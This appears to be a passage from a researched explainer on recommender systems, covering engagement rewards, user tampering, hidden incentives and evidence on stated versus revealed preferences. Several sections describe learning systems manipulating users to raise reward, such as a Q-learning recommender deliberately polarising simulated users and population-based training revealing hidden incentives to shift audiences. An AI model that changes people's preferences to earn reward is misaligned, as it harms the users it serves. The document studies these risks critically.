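Wang and colleagues describe a chain in which deeper actions lead to longer sessions, longer sessions to faster returns, and faster returns to retention. They found, for instance, that the median user came back about 2.2 hours sooner after a session of more than five minutes than after a shorter one. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. The user's hidden state could easily explain some of it, since a person with a strong habit or a free week will have longer sessions and come back sooner, whatever Pinterest shows.

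The team turned these findings into three "downstream rewards":

- The reward for deeper sessions adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a Pin in the same session, with later ones counting less.
- A penalty applies when users open a Pin, close it almost at once and do nothing further with what they find.
- The reward for new interests applies when users engage with a Pin unlike anything in their established interests.

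Pinterest uses these rewards to train its ranking model, not an RL policy. For the first two, the model learns to predict the reward for each Pin, and the ranking formula combines that prediction with predictions of immediate saves and clicks. For the third, Pins that earn the reward count double in training. This is a simple form of looking ahead, because the ranking favours Pins that tend to come before long, active sessions but doesn't plan the session.

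Live tests on the home feed ran for three to four weeks on 1.5% of traffic. Pinterest reports the results separately for core users and other users. A successful session is again one with at least one key action, such as a save.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core / other users | Total time spent, core / other users |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% / +0.48% | +0.09% / +0.10% |
| Penalty for quick exits | +0.16% / +0.16% | +0.46% / +0.24% |
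| New interests | +0.10% / +0.10% | +0.16% / +0.11% |

The effect on retention was small. The reward for deeper sessions raised the number of weekly active users by about 0.1%, and a version for notifications raised it by 0.11%. These results show that the company can increase return visits by rewarding what happens later in a session, but a test of a few weeks can't show whether people stay for months.

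The penalty for quick exits failed at first because it didn't account for the user's state. It counted closing a Pin within one second as a bad sign for everyone. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period the less frequent users became less engaged and came back less. Separate analysis of the groups showed that core users who stay on a Pin for less than a second rarely do anything further. For other users, the dividing line was nearer half a second, so the penalty had counted some of their normal browsing against the Pins they viewed. Pinterest changed the limit to half a second for this group, and in a month-long test the trends in daily and weekly use stayed positive for both groups.

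## When does a system gain by changing its users?

In the earlier example of calm and hooked users, nobody's state ever changed, so the app could only find out who was hooked and act on it. Now suppose that each clip hooks a calm user with probability 0.2. A hooked user stays hooked while the clips continue, and a calm user who gets only articles stays calm. As before, calm users click on 50% of articles and 40% of clips, while hooked users click on 30% of articles and 80% of clips.

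### How far ahead the system has to look

Take a calm user, let the app know the user's state, and set γ to 0.9. If the app always shows articles, it earns 0.5 now and is in the same position one visit later. The expected discounted sum of clicks, A, therefore satisfies A = 0.5 + γA, which gives

A = 0.5 / (1 − γ) = 5.0

By the same reasoning, a hooked user who keeps getting clips is worth

H = 0.8 / (1 − γ) = 8.0

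A calm user who gets clips yields 0.4 now and becomes hooked with probability 0.2, so

C = 0.4 + γ(0.2H + 0.8C)

C = (0.4 + 0.2γH) / (1 − 0.8γ) = 1.84 / 0.28 ≈ 6.57

Always showing clips is worth about 6.57 and always showing articles 5.0, even though a calm user likes articles better. To find the lowest γ at which clips win, put the formula for H into C and multiply out the denominators. C is larger than A when

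0.4(1 − γ) + 0.16γ > 0.5(1 − 0.8γ)

which simplifies to 0.16γ > 0.1, or γ > 0.625.

Considering a single clip gives the same threshold. Showing it loses 0.1 clicks today, and with probability 0.2 it adds 0.3 clicks to every later visit. The system gains overall if 0.2 × 0.3 × γ/(1 − γ) is more than 0.1, which requires γ > 0.625. This threshold is not very high. For comparison, VK's music recommender uses a γ of 0.9 within a listening session. But the threshold depends heavily on how easily people change. If a clip hooked only one calm user in a hundred, γ would have to exceed 0.97.

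The calculation shows only when the system gains from a change in the user, not whether being hooked is bad for the user. A music service that gradually taught someone to love jazz could gain in exactly the same way.

### Causal influence diagrams

On a real service nobody knows these probabilities. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check for an incentive from the causal structure alone. The method uses a causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows with no loops. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what it is trying to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow means one thing influences another, and an arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides.

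In their diagram of content recommendation, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The system chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts then influence those opinions, which in turn affect the clicks.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can raise its utility by influencing X. Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. The user's influenced opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions don't, because no post can change what someone thought beforehand.

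Formally, a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its expected utility would change when X changed as if the system had made a different choice, while its actual choice stayed the same. Suppose a calm user has two visits left, and ignore discounting. The app shows an article today and whatever suits the user's state tomorrow, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 click. If the app still showed the article today but the user's state developed as if it had shown a clip, tomorrow's expected clicks would rise to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56. The app therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's state. The article is still the best choice today, because actually showing a clip would lose 0.1 expected clicks today and gain only 0.06 tomorrow.

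So an incentive can exist without being strong enough to affect what the system does. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't compare the strength of incentives, and that whoever draws one must already know the causal relationships. The definition also leaves out side effects, which are changes a policy causes in people that don't increase its reward.

### What counts as user tampering?

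Kasirzadeh and Evans apply these diagrams to recommenders that use reinforcement learning. They add a node for the user's hidden interests, which Alice and Bob's identical click records failed to capture. One path in their diagram runs from a recommendation to the user's recorded response and on to the reward. This is the path the designers intended. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's interests, then to later responses and later rewards. User tampering means using this second path, and they define it in two steps:

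- Tampering is *learnable* if the system can influence the user's hidden interests and doing so could raise its expected reward.
- A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later interests.

In the clip example with γ = 0.9, the app shows clips to calm users. It would show them articles if clips hooked nobody, so the app exploits tampering. With γ = 0.5, it shows calm users articles whether or not clips can hook them. A hooked user would still bring in more clicks, so the incentive remains, but the app would lose more clicks by showing clips to a calm user than it would gain later, after discounting.

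A researcher can easily apply the second definition in a simulation by switching off the system's effect on users and training it again, but can't switch off that effect in a live service.

Researchers had suggested that manipulating users might be a form of reward-function tampering, in which a system interferes with how its reward function scores outcomes. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree. In a recommender, manipulation changes how likely the user is to click, but a click is worth 1 both before and after. Because the user is part of the environment, Kasirzadeh and Evans class the problem as tampering with the transition function.

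The distinction rules out several known remedies, which assume that the hidden quantity the system might tamper with leaves no trace in the states the system observes. A recommender can't satisfy that assumption, because it learns from clicks and clicks depend on the user's interests. One remedy that might still work is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the model would also have to track changes in interests that users undergo for their own reasons.

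### A simulation with political posts

To see whether a standard algorithm would exploit tampering, they built a small simulated service. It makes 30 recommendations to each user and chooses each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The five users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
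| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, posts from the opposing side make a user more partisan. Each time a left-wing user gets a right-wing post, the chance that they click on later left-wing posts goes up by a random factor, to a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can harden people's existing views.

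The algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. Its state recorded how many posts from each source the user had received and clicked on. The reward was 1 for each click, and the discount factor γ was 0.999.

For left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses revealed the user's type. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts to these users, who were now more left-wing than before. The policy for right-wing users was the same with left and right swapped. Centrist users got recommendations that matched their initial tastes, because the system had nothing to gain by changing them.

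The middle phase can increase total clicks. Suppose seven right-wing posts raise the strong-left user's click rate on left-wing posts from 0.40 to the maximum of 0.75. The system loses 0.3 clicks on each of the seven, or 2.1 in total. Every later left-wing post then gets an extra 0.35 clicks, so six of them make up the loss, with about nine of the 30 recommendations still to come.

The same three phases appeared when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the policy on four new users with different starting tastes, so the algorithm is unlikely to have just memorised a sequence for each of the original five users.

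Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the Q-learning recommender with a crude policy similar to a bandit, which made random recommendations for the first third of the session and then always used the source with the best record so far. The two earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because Q-learning kept arriving at the tampering policy in repeated training runs, although another policy did about as well without it. But the comparison policy also polarised users. About three of its ten random posts came from the opposing side, which accidentally made users more partisan, and the policy then collected the extra clicks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would lose by leaving people's opinions alone.

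Their choice of algorithm also limits the result. They used the simple, tabular form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, but industrial systems use neural networks that may never converge to it. So the simulation shows the best policy in this small world, but not whether a large system would learn it.

### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

A system can make its task easier by changing users' opinions or by driving away users who are hard to please. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, which leaves its recommender with a more predictable audience. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a system's input data that its own outputs cause. They don't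 consider such a shift bad in itself, since a collision alarm that works well also causes one by reducing the number of collisions.

Their main concern is when a learning algorithm will use such a shift to improve its score. They distinguish three things:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
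- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

If some types of user on a news site are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive away the harder-to-predict users. A myopic algorithm may hide this incentive, because it doesn't account for how today's recommendations affect next month's audience. Even when the incentive is revealed, the algorithm may not pursue it, for example because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away, or because the algorithm can improve its score more in other ways.

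This makes good behaviour in a realistic test hard to interpret, since the learner may not have been capable enough to pursue the incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the first test, the learner has to predict two random numbers, each of which averages zero. The best prediction is (0, 0). But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Raising the second prediction above 0.5 adds more than 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. A learner fails the test if it accepts this larger error to get a smaller one later.

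The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward but takes 1 from the next round's. Cooperating, like showing a clip to a calm user, gives up reward now to reach a state that yields more later. The learner is supposed to be myopic, so here it should defect. When Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, ordinary learners almost always passed both tests.

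Adding population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems, changed the results. This method trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still myopic and the reward was the same, but many populations now failed. They failed more often when they were large and when replacements were frequent.

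There are two reasons for this. The selection step can account for longer-term effects than the learners do, because it uses their performance after several rounds. Cooperation is also correlated from one round to the next. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is in the better row of the table and earns 0, while habitual defectors earn −0.5. Selection can therefore favour cooperators even when it is based on a single round.

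The correlation can mislead a myopic learner without any selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with γ = 0 and 10% exploration, and in 10 of 30 runs it ended up cooperating most of the time. Its estimate for "defect" came mostly from rounds after a defection, and its estimate for "cooperate" mostly from rounds after cooperation, so the two looked about equally good. This happened only with a particular starting point, which included one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. From an ordinary start, the algorithm always learned to defect. The result is a poor guide to how other systems will behave, but it shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

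Companies do something similar to population-based training by hand. Suppose a company tests two versions of a myopic recommender on separate groups of users for a month, then keeps the version with more activity. If one version has changed its users in a way that makes them more active, it has an advantage, whatever γ it used. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case, but their first explanation applies to it directly.

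### Context swapping and the simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Normally, each learner has its own copy of the environment, so it can benefit later from changes it makes now. Context swapping moves the learners to a different copy at every step. If one learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the cooperator gains no advantage over the other learners.

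This worked well in the unit tests. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary learners, but populations of ten with a replacement after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Q-learning passed in every run.

They then built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a user would click on. Each time it put an article at the top of a user's page, users of that type became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them. They also became more interested in its topic, on the theory that repeated exposure makes stories more believable.

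With population-based training on accuracy, the recommender's predictions improved faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience. Faster learning alone might explain some of this, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those with population-based training had caused larger shifts above about 60% accuracy and smaller shifts below it. This pattern held as long as the audience started evenly mixed and its mix changed faster than users' interests.

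Here, context swapping had no significant effect on the shifts when combined with population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. This is probably because the copies of the news site develop different audiences over time, so a recommender that suits one may be wrong for the next. Real groups of users differ in the same way, so success in the unit tests is weak evidence that swapping would work on a live service.

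### Does a myopic system leave its users alone?

If planning gives a system a reason to change people, the obvious precaution is to use a bandit, which doesn't plan ahead. This works in the clip example as long as the app can see the user's state. With γ = 0, the app shows calm users articles and never gives up an immediate click to get them hooked.

If the state is hidden again, the clip has the higher expected reward once the probability of "hooked" exceeds one in six, as calculated earlier. Every clip leaves at least a 20% chance that the user is hooked. So after a single clip, perhaps from random exploration, the best choice for the next visit is another clip, whether or not the user clicked on the first. The same holds after each later clip, so the app never goes back to articles, apart from occasional exploration. After ten clips, only about 11% of the users who started out calm are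 still calm.

The app can hook users without exploring. A quarter of calm users ignore their first two articles, which is enough to make the app show them a clip. It makes the best choice for each visit, and in doing so hooks nearly everyone it starts on clips. If clips didn't hook users, the app's estimated probability that a user is hooked would fall to about 7% after an ignored clip, and the app would return to articles. The policy therefore fits Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition, although they wrote it for reinforcement learning and this app doesn't plan ahead.

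Similar feedback loops appear in more general models. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied users whose interests respond to what they see, and found that under mild conditions those interests drift ever further from where they began. In their simulations, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling both caused this drift, although neither plans ahead. Drift was fastest when the recommender knew the user's true interests, followed by Thompson sampling, upper confidence bounds and random recommendations. Better estimates of a user's interests thus sped up the drift. Exploration slows it, and a constant supply of new items can hold it back.

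Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a model in which the process is simple enough to calculate. A list of numbers p describes the user's tastes and another list q describes an item, both scaled to length 1. The user's liking for the item is pᵀq, which runs from −1 to 1 and serves as the reward. After the user sees the item, the tastes become

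p + η(pᵀq)q, scaled back to length 1

where η is how impressionable the user is. People move toward items they like and away from items they dislike.

Suppose a user starts with a liking of 0.5 for an item, with η = 0.1, and the system shows that item repeatedly. The angle between p and q starts at 60°, and its tangent is divided by 1.1 with each showing. The liking rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.995 after thirty. If this item is the user's favourite among those available, a greedy recommender keeps showing it, because it remains the favourite after every showing.

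Total regret in this model, compared with a perfect match at every step, stays below a fixed number however long the process runs. For ordinary bandits, regret keeps growing because learning about the user takes continued exploration. Here the system needs to know only whether the user likes the item at all, because the user's tastes then move toward it. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that a policy can earn high reward by changing people while learning very little about them. If each user gets the nearest available item, users with varied tastes end up clustered around the items on offer, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". With a rich enough set of items, a carefully chosen random mix can keep tastes approximately where they started.

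A myopic system therefore won't give up immediate reward to change its users, but it may change them anyway, and low regret is not evidence that it hasn't.

### What the simulations assume

All these models share a weakness. Their designers assumed that recommendations change people, so finding this effect in the results does not confirm it. Both research groups that built the larger simulations address this problem.

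Krueger and colleagues say that the shift occurs on their news site "by construction". They find that changing the training method, while keeping the same reward and users, makes the shift faster and larger. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that they wanted an environment in which to test for tampering, given that polarisation is possible, and didn't try to model polarisation in detail. They accept that their simulation is less informative about how tampering would look on a real platform. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trains simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr also states that this master's thesis does not prove that such tampering happens now, or that it is even possible with current systems.

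These replies are fair, but they narrow the claim. The simulations are good evidence that standard methods can find and use changes in users that increase reward, but they don't show how much real users change. In the clip example, the required γ rises steeply as the effect on users weakens. A weaker effect is also harder to learn from noisy data, so the incentive could exist on a real service without the algorithm ever acting on it.

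Even the direction of the effect of repetition depends on the model. Repetition makes people like an item more in Dean and Morgenstern's model, but less in the satiation model described earlier. Both effects occur in real life, probably in the same person.

Recent work also considers users who are not passive. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a person who clicks on everything ends up with an opinion between their original one and the one the platform promotes, while someone who gradually uses the platform less drifts back to their original opinion. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) similarly models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from changing too much. Such resistance reduces what a system gains from tampering, but only when users notice the tampering and object to it.

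People's tastes change even without a recommender, so measuring a recommender's effect on them requires a standard of comparison. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares a person's preferences under a given policy with those they would have developed under a baseline policy, and proposes limits on both the total difference and the size of any single step. Micah Carroll and colleagues have proposed estimating such shifts before deployment and penalising them. Both approaches require someone to choose a baseline, and a service that has personalised its feed for years has no obvious neutral one.

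Behaviour on the platform can also change when users' tastes have not. Suppose a service shows people more science videos for two weeks, and their feeds still contain more science a month later. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how this could happen without any change in taste. The system may have underestimated these users' interest in science and rarely shown them any, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign supplied that data, and the system then recommended more science to users who had liked it all along.

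## Why can engagement rise while users become worse off?

A recommender can serve people badly without changing them. Even if users' tastes and weaknesses stay the same and the company wants its users to be happy, the company sees only what they do, so it treats a longer visit or an extra click as a sign that they got more of what they wanted. Economists call this inference revealed preference. It goes wrong when people do things they would rather not do, or when the company can see what people chose but not how much they valued it.

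### A user with two selves

A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a model in which every user has two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item it has just seen. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead, and decides whether to visit the service in the first place. Three numbers describe the content:

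- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, which costs 1.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost 1 each.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness".

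System 2 decides only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. If p, the probability that an item appeals to system 1, is 0.5, that happens once every 2 items on average. If p is 0.9, it happens once every 10.

A session therefore has two parts. In the first, the user wants to be there. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − 1 after subtracting the cost of time. In the second, system 2 has had enough but can't leave until system 1 loses interest, which takes another p/(1 − p) items. Adding the two parts gives

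items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility per session = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero.

If q = 0.9 and v = 2, the user wants 10 items and gains 1 from each. With p = 0.5, the user overruns by 1 item on average, so the session has 11 items and a utility of 9. With p = 0.9, the user overruns by 9 items on average. The session grows to 19 items, an increase of 73%, while its utility falls to 1.

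If p rises slightly further, past 0.909, the user's utility turns negative and the user quits. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then suddenly collapse, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when the company can vary only p, the value that maximises session length gives the user zero utility.

The company can't detect this from session lengths alone, because the log doesn't record when the user stopped wanting to continue. Suppose the company had instead found content that people wanted more of, so that the user wanted 18 items and still overran by 1. The average session would again be 19 items, but its utility would be 17. Even the full distribution of session lengths wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because swapping the values of p and q leaves it unchanged.

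Comparing long sessions with short ones can also mislead. In the example with p = 0.5, a user's longer sessions are better on average, because most of them are long for a good reason. But raising p from 0 to 0.5 made the average session longer and lowered its utility from 10 to 9. So a company could correctly find that people are happier after long sessions and still harm them by making sessions longer.

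In the model, a user's welfare includes only what system 2 values. Kleinberg and colleagues openly choose to treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Someone who thinks idle enjoyment has some value, even when the user had planned to stop, will judge the loss at p = 0.9 to be smaller.

### When longer sessions are good news

Moreish content is sometimes better content. Suppose that an item's value rises with its moreishness, from 2 to 2 + 0.4p:

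| p | Items per session | Utility if every item is worth 2 | Utility if items are worth 2 + 0.4p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 4.6 |

In the last column, the first increase in engagement is good for the user and the second is bad.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the best content for users, then either it is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second case can happen without any lapse of self-control. Suppose people want to learn how to fix a tap, and the videos aren't moreish at all (p = 0). If a guide takes two videos worth 5 each, its utility is 8 after subtracting 1 per video for the time spent watching. If it takes ten videos worth 1.5 each, its utility is only 5, but engagement is five times as high.

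They also prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best utility available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.05 and the average value is always between 1.95 and 2.05. If the best content for the user produces sessions of 10 items, with a total utility of about 10, the most engaging content gives the user at most about 1.1 less.

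A company can look for signs that people are using its product more than they want to. If many people leave as soon as the feed suggests a break, they were probably no longer staying by choice. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the extra time is probably unwanted. Each inference needs an assumption about how the feature affects people, which the usage data can't supply.

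### Rare tastes

Users can lose out even if they always pick what they value most. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a service that shows two items per visit, from which the user picks one or neither. Popular items have an average value of 1 to everyone, and picking neither has an average value of 0. Niche items are worth (1 − f)/f to their fans, a small fraction f of users, and −1 to everyone else, so their average value over all users is zero. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. Random variation affects every choice, and the service can identify the fans only by watching what people pick.

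Engagement here is the chance that the user picks something, which is 84.5% when the system shows two popular items. Fans pick a niche item almost every time they see one, so finding a fan adds about 15.5 percentage points to engagement on each later visit. The gain can't be larger, because a click counts as 1 whether the item was worth 1 or 99 to the user. Showing a niche item to test whether someone is a fan lowers engagement among the other users, since only 75.5% of them pick anything when one of the two items is niche.

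Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows anyone a niche item. The threshold depends on how much weight the service gives to future engagement. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formulas imply a threshold of roughly six fans per thousand users. Above that, even a service that optimises only for engagement has a reason to look for fans.

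Their alternative, called PEAR, begins by showing each user one popular and one niche item. It continues until the probability that the user is a fan falls below its starting value, then shows only popular items. Since a fan hardly ever passes up a niche item, a single refusal is enough. The test lasts about 1.1 visits for a typical non-fan and costs about a tenth of a click in total. The table compares PEAR with always showing popular items, for the case where fans are extremely rare:

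| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient service can thus raise average utility by half and lose almost no engagement. But the size of the gain depends on the assumption that the average value of niche items stays at zero however few fans they have, so halving the number of fans doubles what each fan gets. With one fan per thousand users, that fan gains about 999 per visit and everyone else loses slightly. If there were a limit on how much anyone can enjoy a video, the average gain would shrink toward zero as fans became rarer.

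In simulations, Besbes and colleagues replaced the two fixed values with a continuous range of tastes and assumed the service knew none of them beforehand. When strong niche tastes were rare, a simple policy of testing first and then customising still raised utility a lot while giving up little engagement. The researchers did not model boredom, changing tastes or conflicts within the user.

This weakness affects any reward that only records whether the user picked something, such as Spotify's reward of 1 if the user streams anything from the Home page. Watch time contains more information, but *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on short videos, notes that it depends partly on video length and doesn't always reflect interest.

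### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares an engagement ranking with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

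The comparison with the newest tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, both lists will contain anger, so only the difference between the lists is due to the ranking. The effects below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers typically vary.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
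| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 SD |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service. Milli and colleagues found that people only slightly preferred its tweets overall to those they would have seen without ranking, and that they liked its political tweets less than the unranked ones. The gap between engagement and stated preference was therefore concentrated in politics, where the ranking also selected the angriest tweets.

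Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each reader most wanted out of the same twenty or so. It contained less anger and hostility, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore give people more of what they already believe.

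Participants in the study by Milli and colleagues could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content in their data without showing people more from their own side.

The audit covered one point in time and a small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had selected. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. It also measured what people said they wanted to see, which isn't the same as what is good for them.

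Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young Americans why the news they engage with differs from the news they say they want. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources, and they blamed feeds that rank by engagement. When asked to put together a feed for an invented person, they made one that they rated as more satisfying than an engagement-maximising feed. The study excluded people who showed no gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with, so it doesn't measure how common the gap is.

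### Time people would rather not have spent

Researchers can measure unwanted use more directly by giving people a way to stop and seeing whether they use it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran such an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, described in *Digital addiction* (2026). Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

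To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Using the apps less for a while also made people want to use them less later. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits, which took effect the next day. The feature was optional, but 89% of the group used it, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they simply enjoyed every minute.

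Allcott and colleagues fit an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

The harm per hour appears to be small. Allcott and colleagues put the welfare loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or less than 30 cents for each of about 17 unwanted hours. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an unwanted item is worth nothing and the user loses the full value of what they would otherwise have done, but most real unwanted use seems to be only slightly worse than the alternative. Paying people to cut back raised an overall index of well-being by only 0.09 SD, mainly through better concentration. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

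Participants had responded to Facebook ads, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, so offering the feature alone would probably have had less effect. Reweighting the sample to match the US population increased the estimated self-control problem. The experiment also predates the spread of short-video feeds. It changed how long people used the apps but not how the apps ranked content, so it can't show how much of the 48 minutes is due to engagement-based ranking.

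### The case for engagement

People can overuse something and still be much better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that American social media users together lose about $20 billion a year from overuse. They compare this with estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

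Personalised recommendations also help people find things. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million Netflix users. They estimate that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it returned to the kind of algorithm it used a decade earlier. Among users who were shown a title, exposure alone explained little of its success. Matching the title to people who would respond to the recommendation explained about six times as much.

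These figures also measure engagement, and several members of the team work for Netflix. Zielnicki and colleagues expect higher retention to reflect greater benefit to users but decline to put a precise value on that benefit. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes how Netflix treats plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for long-term retention, which relies on a similar assumption.

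Online shops provide better evidence, because shoppers pay for what they choose and can return it. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, used a large randomised experiment at a furniture retailer that Zielnicki and colleagues identify as Wayfair. Some shoppers saw personalised rankings and the rest saw the same list of bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search and buy more. Donnelly and colleagues conclude from a model of how people search that it also raised consumer surplus substantially, even though the algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, point out that the gains were spread unevenly among shoppers.

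Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, report a two-year experiment with 9 million Wayfair shoppers that showed a benefit from personalisation without relying on a model. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. If the rankings had merely tempted them into buying more, they would presumably have returned more of their purchases.

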